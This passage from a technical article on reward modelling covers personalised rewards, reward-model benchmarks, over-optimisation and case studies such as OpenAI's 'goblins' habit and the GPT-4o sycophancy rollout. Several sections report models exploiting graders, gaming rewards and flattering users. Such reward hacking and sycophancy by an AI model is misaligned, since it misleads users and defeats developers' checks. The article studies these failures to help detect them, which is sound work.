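| Shorter and equally friendly | (1, 0) | 50% | 73% | 75% |
| Shorter but less friendly | (1, −1) | 50% | 73% | 70% |
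| Equally long and friendlier | (0, 1) | 50% | 50% | 57% |

The weights start at zero. With a step size of 1, each update adds $\sum_s(1-p_s)\,d_s-\beta w$, where $p_s$ is the predicted probability of choice $s$. The first update is $0.5\,(1,0)+0.5\,(1,-1)+0.5\,(0,1)=(1,0)$, because the second and third choices cancel on friendliness. In the next update, the third choice has more influence than the second because its predicted probability is lower, and the weights move to (1.04, 0.23). They settle at about (1.10, 0.26), so this user appears to value brevity about four times as much as friendliness.

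Without the penalty, the weights would grow forever. Any positive weight on friendliness, paired with a larger one on brevity, ranks all three pairs correctly, and scaling both up makes the predictions more confident. Even with the penalty, three answers leave the user's weights very uncertain, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises methods that keep only one estimate of each user's weights.

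Users need to answer fewer questions if the questions are chosen well. Shenfeld and colleagues ask about the pair of responses whose score difference is most uncertain given the answers so far. In the example, they would next compare a short, friendly response with a long, stiff one, since in no earlier pair was one response both shorter and friendlier than the other. This way, 15 answers worked as well as more than 40 answers to random questions.

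### Gains with simulated users

Barreto and colleagues invented users who each like or dislike 13 measurable traits of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 61,000 response pairs, and it learned features from the users' choices alone. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time, better than a shared model. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each user did not help, which suggests that the features must be learned in training that distinguishes between people.

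Their theory also suggests how to spend a labelling budget. With $m$ people making $n$ comparisons each, the main term in their error bound for a fixed model is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac1m\Big(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\Big)},$$

where the two variances describe how much the model's loss varies within and between people. If they are equal, 100 people making 100 comparisons each give a bound about seven times as large as 10,000 people making one each. In practice each person has to answer several questions, because one answer says little about individual weights. The people also have to differ in the right ways. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that demographic variety doesn't help unless it comes with different tastes on the features that decide which response is best.

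Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 84 simulated users and on PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 real participants. Language models supplied additional choices for the PRISM participants. With fewer than ten answers per user, personal rewards separated preferred from rejected responses 10–15% better than a shared reward model. Separate models trained for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do equally well.

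They also recruited 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices to set their weights, then compared personalised responses with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. However, the study did not include responses optimised for the average volunteer, so tastes that most volunteers shared may explain part of this result.

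### Do personal weights help with real people?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, $w_u=\bar w+\delta_u$. They fitted the weights to real choices from PRISM and from 200 people in Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, the full model was right about 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the reward model it started from. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the gain came from the shared part. For new users, fitting personal weights to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the shared weights, and fitting them to 50 comparisons brought no gain.

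The method can detect strong personal preferences. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. Real differences between users may be weaker, or the frozen features of the ordinary reward model may not capture them well. The labels may also explain the contrast with Shenfeld and colleagues' success on PRISM, since a language model playing a participant probably follows the participant's profile more consistently than the real person would.

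Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the published code for LoRe, an earlier method of the same kind. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so the reward model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%. A useful check for any such system is to compare how well each user's own weights, the shared weights and a random other user's weights predict that user's held-out choices. If all three do equally well, the personal weights add nothing.

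### Hidden user types and written preferences

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced an earlier approach, variational preference learning (VPL). One network infers a short vector describing the user from their past choices, and the reward model uses that vector to score responses. A new user needs no separate fitting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, VPL scored 78% after five answers and their own method scored 77%, but after 20 answers VPL scored 80% and their method 85%.

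The simplest alternative is to write the user's preferences into the prompt. PRISM's participants had described how they wanted a model to behave. Responses that followed these descriptions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for fitted weights after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Language models judged these comparisons and had also supplied training labels, so the test may favour the fitted weights.

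Putting a user's past choices in the prompt has a different weakness, which is that the reward model may overlook which responses the user preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models to read a user's earlier comparisons, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same, although the labels now described someone with the opposite tastes. The models did use the examples, which raised training accuracy from 48% to 97% in one case, but they probably relied on cues such as the topics the user had asked about. The paper's alternative method changes a few of the network's weights in proportion to the difference between its internal states for the chosen and rejected responses, much like the first update in the worked example. It improved accuracy over earlier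 methods by up to 5.85 percentage points.

### Scores on 2026 benchmarks

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and one that avoided them. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model preferred the response that met the criteria, in results from April.

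| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | **72.4** | **75.9** | **75.5** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| VPL, 8 billion parameters | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |

These scores measure personalisation only indirectly, because the reward models saw no information about the user. The models could still beat chance because the personal criteria overlap with general quality. Human raters also gave the rejected responses lower marks for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage in judging text it had written. VPL was designed to use several comparisons per user, which it did not have here.

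Adding the user's raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy. Having a separate model first turn the history into a list of likely criteria restored accuracy and often raised it above the original score. Ma and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how well a reward model works in use. Across six reward models, the benchmark's ranking correlated at 0.26 with results from best-of-16 sampling and at 0.37 with results from PPO. Both correlations were higher than those for two older benchmarks, but with only six models this is weak evidence.

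Results from two other papers are no more encouraging. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores of small trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses, similar to those of the better grading models. *UXBench Pro* (2026) finds that the measured benefit of personalisation depends heavily on which users the test includes and on whether the evaluator knows them. Personalisation helped most when the right answer depended on the user and the conversation had not yet revealed enough about them.

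### The goblins in ChatGPT

A reward for one group of users can change the responses everyone else gets. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a case that began with a personality setting in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overly familiar, and OpenAI checked the model's responses for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked the team to check for "goblin" and "gremlin" too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

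With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, especially for users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions were to use playful language and show enthusiasm about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy responses as in others.

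The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. During training, mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses generated without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses generated with them.

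The habit could then spread through the training data. Developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for supervised training, so a word that the reward made more common can become even more common. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

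OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

Training with a reward in one condition can also change the model's responses in others, because all conditions share the same network. A weight-conditioned policy carries the same risk. Developers who train on personal rewards should therefore compare the model's responses without any personal setting before and after training. They should also keep personalised responses out of general training data unless they have checked them. Using a personal reward only to choose among finished responses leaves the network unchanged, but the chosen responses can still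 affect later models if developers train on them.

### Flattery, narrow views and shared limits

A personal reward can learn to favor flattery. If a user regularly chooses responses that agree with them, the fitted weights will reward agreement, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that preferred responses in three sets of human choices were only slightly more agreeable than rejected ones, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. But this average reveals little about the minority of users who consistently choose flattery, whose personal rewards would favor it most.

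In the same study, giving models a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that profiles and stored memories narrowed the range of useful options that models suggested. Both studies put the information about the user in the prompt, so they don't show how much a reward fitted to the user would add.

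*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that personalising a 7-billion-parameter reward model lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

One reply is to personalise only some components and fix the others for everyone:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_j v_j\,f_j(x,y)+\sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

The components $f_j$ might be accuracy and safety, with the same weights $v_j$ for all users, while the personal weights cover matters such as length and tone. Barreto and colleagues mention that an advantage of the linear form is that such components are easy to add. *APM* (2026) argues that personalising style raises fewer concerns about narrow views than personalising content, because it doesn't directly change the information users receive.

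A large enough personal weight can override a shared objective even when the shared weight is fixed. Suppose a customer wrongly insists that the warranty covers a kettle they dropped. A correct reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for warmth, while a reply that agrees with the customer scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for warmth. With a shared weight of 2 on accuracy and a personal weight of 3 on warmth, the wrong reply gets the higher total, 3 to 2. Limiting personal weights to 1.5 would give the correct reply the higher total, and a gate on accuracy would do so whatever the personal weight.

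Learned features can also reintroduce a reward for flattery. People who like warm replies may often have chosen ones that agreed with them, so a feature that appears to measure warmth may partly measure agreement. Developers can test for this with pairs of equally warm replies, where one corrects the user's mistake and the other accepts it. If the feature scores the accepting reply higher, its weight should not vary by user.

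## Testing a combined reward

A rising combined reward is weak evidence that a model is improving. Verma's search agent earned more reward while answering fewer questions correctly, and only a separate accuracy test showed the decline. Developers can find many such faults in a reward before training by testing it on a few hundred saved responses. Others show up only in measurements that the policy isn't trained on.

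### Before training

Developers should first compare each scorer with held-out human judgements, one objective at a time, on responses from the model they are about to train. Modest differences in accuracy matter. On medical criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of judgements and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. The policy's exploitation of GPT-4o-mini grew during training, while its exploitation of GPT-OSS-120B didn't. The direction of the errors matters too, because a policy can exploit undeserved credit. A third scorer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37.1% of criteria and wrongly rejected only 1.0%.

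Developers should next check how the scorers correlate with each other and with response length, after subtracting each prompt's average score. Without this subtraction, two scorers may appear to agree because both give low scores on hard questions, even if they disagree about which answer to each question is better.

A reward that agrees well with true quality on ordinary responses can still overrate a response that the model will learn to produce in training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, where the reward is 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

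| Response | Probability | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.64** |

Across the model's ordinary responses, reward and true quality correlate at 0.88, yet the worst response earns the most.

Since such responses are rare before training, developers have to write them by hand. For each component, they can write a response that satisfies it and fails at everything else, then check that it scores lower than a plain, useful reply. Suppose the online shop gives a weight of 0.4 to solving the problem and 0.2 each to correct statements, brevity and tone. "Thank you so much for getting in touch!" solves nothing, but it is short, friendly and free of false statements, so it scores 0.6. A reply that issues the right refund and explains it correctly, but is stiff and too long, also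 scores 0.6. Because the two tie, this reward needs a gate or different weights before training.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained model

Public benchmarks offer a quicker way to compare reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. In the first five areas, the reward model must score the one good response above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Ties prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers. For these, the score also depends on whether the gap in reward between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

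The benchmark predicts best-of-$n$ results well. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their choices on other tasks. The benchmark predicts training results much less reliably. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 SFT, with PPO, and the table shows five of these reward models. The last two columns aren't comparable because they average different sets of tasks.

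| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, both datasets | **72.9** | **56.4** | 54.5 |
| Same model as the policy, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | **60.4** |
| Same model as the policy, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Same model as the policy, Tulu data only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same, with a very low benchmark score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

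The policy scored 54.1 before training, so the reward model with the best benchmark score barely improved it. Reward models did better when they were built from the same model family as the policy and trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Among those, differences in benchmark score between about 50 and 69 had almost no effect on the policy's results. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out reward models that score low, but a high score isn't enough reason to choose one.

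The original RewardBench had a similar problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores correlated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce better chat models. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable.

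One reason may be that graders can choose the right response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two grading models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, such as praising bullet points when the real difference was empathy.

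Across the graders used to train policies, a grader's ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's quality. When a choice counted as correct only if the grader's reasons were also right, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The comparison covers few graders, several of them trained by the same team, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote reference explanations and judged whether the graders' reasons matched them. Even so, asking a grader for its reasons and reading a sample of them takes little effort.

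For counselling dialogue, a specialised benchmark may help, though *PRMB* (2026) correlated only slightly better with best-of-$n$ results than RewardBench 2 did (0.70 against 0.63). If the combination rule turns scores into probabilities, as the log-sigmoid does, those probabilities also have to be accurate, so it may help to test them separately. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that reward models with accurate probabilities tend to rank responses well, though some do only one of these well.

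The most direct way to test a combined reward is to briefly train the intended policy on it. Developers who have already trained on each reward alone to choose an anchor can reuse those runs.

### During training

Developers should plot each component of the reward separately, along with response length, the KL divergence from the reference model and a quality measure that training doesn't use. The three-response example shows why that quality measure is necessary. Suppose the system samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

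| Samples | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.613 | **0.84** |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | **0.635** | 0.54 |

At first, selection mostly replaces B with A, and quality improves. With more samples, the bad response C appears more often and is selected whenever it appears.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern at OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. Its choices between responses trained smaller proxy reward models, and the team then optimised a policy against each proxy. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the change in the gold score closely followed

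$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d=a/2b$ and $d=e^{a/b-1}$. For example, if $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-$n$, true quality peaks at a KL of 4, or about 150 samples, and returns to its starting level at 16.

Larger proxy models and more training data delayed or reduced the damage. A KL penalty made training stop at a smaller distance but did not improve the gold score at that distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

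Not every imperfect reward produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer with the same error on every response still ranks them correctly. Errors cause problems when they favour some responses over others.

With current models, a stronger grader's scores can still rise and then fall during training. *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on a separate set of medical questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Dropping about half the criteria at random at each step reduced that decline to 16.4 points.

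Claude may be too strict, but a constant bias would only shift its curve up or down, not make it fall while the other rises. Errors that change as the policy changes could cause that, so developers should also read the responses. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for scoring every rollout.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, sample responses $y$ from the current policy and measure how much less likely each response is without the rubric:

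$$\Delta=\text{average of }\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})}{\text{length of }y}.$$

$\Delta$ rises towards zero as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In four runs, $\Delta$ correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. With the weak grader, the training reward never indicated when to stop training. This check can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

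A model can become less accurate even when its KL divergence is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning run in which accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. The measured reward rose over the same period, and the logged KL divergence was only about 0.007.

Scorers can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Developers should therefore repeat the accuracy check on fresh responses during training. They should also train more than once, because in another experiment the survey covers, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

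### Comparing trade-offs after training

A trade-off curve plots each trained policy by its average score on each objective. Hypervolume summarizes the curve as one number. With two objectives, it is the area of all score combinations that at least one policy matches or beats, measured from a chosen reference point.

Suppose three policies score (0.9, 0.3), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.9), and the reference point is (0, 0). The third policy covers an area of $0.4\times0.9=0.36$. The second adds $(0.8-0.4)\times0.6=0.24$, and the first adds $(0.9-0.8)\times0.3=0.03$, for a total of 0.63. The next table compares these three policies with the single policy that a rival method produced, which scored (0.75, 0.75).

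| Reference point | Three policies | One balanced policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | **0.630** | 0.563 |
| (0.35, 0.24) | 0.183 | **0.204** |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.120 | **0.158** |

The winner changes with the reference point, even though the policies stay the same. A distant reference point gives more credit to extreme policies. The second row follows a common rule, also used by Lee and colleagues, of taking the lowest score on each objective and subtracting a tenth of the range. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets the point in much the same way and warns that results can be very sensitive to it. Because the lowest scores come from all the methods in the comparison, adding one bad method can change every method's hypervolume.

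In the last row, the reference point is set at the lowest scores, so the first and third policies contribute nothing. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 and measures from the origin, which has the same effect if the minimum comes from the policies under comparison. *APEX* (2026) uses the untrained model as the reference in its main results, which makes the number easier to interpret because only policies that beat the untrained model on every objective contribute to it.

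Hypervolume also depends on the units of each objective. Multiplying one objective's scores and its reference value by ten makes every hypervolume ten times as large without changing the ranking. A nonlinear transformation can change the ranking, and so can adding a constant to the scores without moving the reference point. Papers should therefore report the points and the reference point, not just the hypervolume.

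To learn what each component contributes, developers can train again with one component removed and everything else unchanged. One run per version may not be enough. If half of all runs collapse by chance, two identical designs will give opposite results half the time. Removing a component can also change how much the others influence training, because GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward.

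### Abilities that no component covers

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, November 2026) shows what can happen to abilities that the reward doesn't cover. The researchers used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model that handles English and eight Indian languages. They rewarded performance on mathematics, structured outputs, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions, but no reward depended on the language of the answer. For a second version, trained separately from the same starting model, they added instructions in Indian languages, a reward for using the right script and a penalty for repetition.

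| Test | Before | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.7 | 84.8 | **86.8** |
| Finding answers in Indian-language passages (F1) | 36.5 | 17.2 | **50.4** |
| Following instructions in Hindi | 52.7 | 50.6 | **72.3** |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 51.4 | **61.3** | 48.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 66.7 | **77.3** | 63.3 |

The first version gained 36 points on MATH but lost 19 on finding answers in Indian-language passages. It gained 12 on the English version of the same passage test, so an English-only evaluation would have missed the loss. The share of Indian-language questions it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. When some responses to a prompt were in Latin script and others in an Indian script, the Latin-script responses earned 0.17 more reward on average, mainly on structured outputs and workplace tasks. Raj and colleagues treat this reward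 difference as only a possible cause, because the responses also differed in other ways.

The second version recovered the lost ability but did worse at programming and general knowledge. Its training data, group size and advantage calculation changed along with the reward, so nobody can tell which change helped. On another test, it answered in the right script less often than the starting model, even though it was rewarded for using the right script.

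Next, the team trained the second version with a grading model that read the whole answer. Within 20 steps, the passage score fell from 50.4 to 17.7. The grader may have scored full explanations higher than the short quotations that the test requires. Training the model to imitate an earlier version of itself raised the score to 47.1.

Even the MATH gain is hard to interpret. The share of responses with a final answer in the expected box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. More frequent boxing accounts for about 95% of the gain, so the model may have learned more about presenting answers than about mathematics. An earlier comparison used the wrong starting checkpoint and showed a 40-point gain on the AIME competition, but the gain was only 1.5 points with the right one. These are single runs, but it is easy to mistake a formatting gain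 for a mathematical one or to use the wrong checkpoint, and both mistakes are easy to check for.

### How GPT-4o's flattery passed its tests

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

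OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. For example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.2. The honest reply still leads by 0.1 with either change alone but trails by 0.1 with both, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

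Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. But such trials measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and those ratings were also the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", mostly because of its tone, but the company trusted the user trial over the testers. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

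OpenAI completed the release on April 25. By April 27, it had judged the model's behaviour unacceptable and changed its system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests, let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and sometimes let volunteers try new models before launch. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results from training runs that left out individual changes, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

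As with the goblins, people noticed something odd before the standard measurements did. The last row of the table below covers such cases.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The total rises while the main component falls | An easy reward is displacing the main objective | Pay the easy reward only when the main one succeeds |
| The training grader's score rises while an independent judge's falls | The policy is exploiting the grader | Read newly credited responses and test the checkpoint at the judge's peak |
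| Every component rises along with length | The scorers share a length bias | Compare responses of equal length |
| One component never improves | It rarely varies within a group, or another reward opposes it | Measure its spread and correlations within each prompt |
| A highly ranked reward model trains a poor policy | It comes from another model family or learned from different prompts | Measure its accuracy on the policy's own responses |
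| Only some runs collapse | The policy finds a rare exploit by chance | Train with more random seeds and search for repeated outputs |
| Hypervolume improves but the responses don't | The reference point favours extreme policies | Plot the points and try another reference |
| A benchmark score jumps suddenly | The answers have a new format, or the baseline is wrong | Regrade without format rules and confirm the starting checkpoint |
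| An untrained ability declines | No reward covers it, or a grader favours another style | Add training data and reward terms in separate runs |
| Users approve but expert testers are uneasy | The trial measures what training rewarded | Write a test for the testers' concern before launch |
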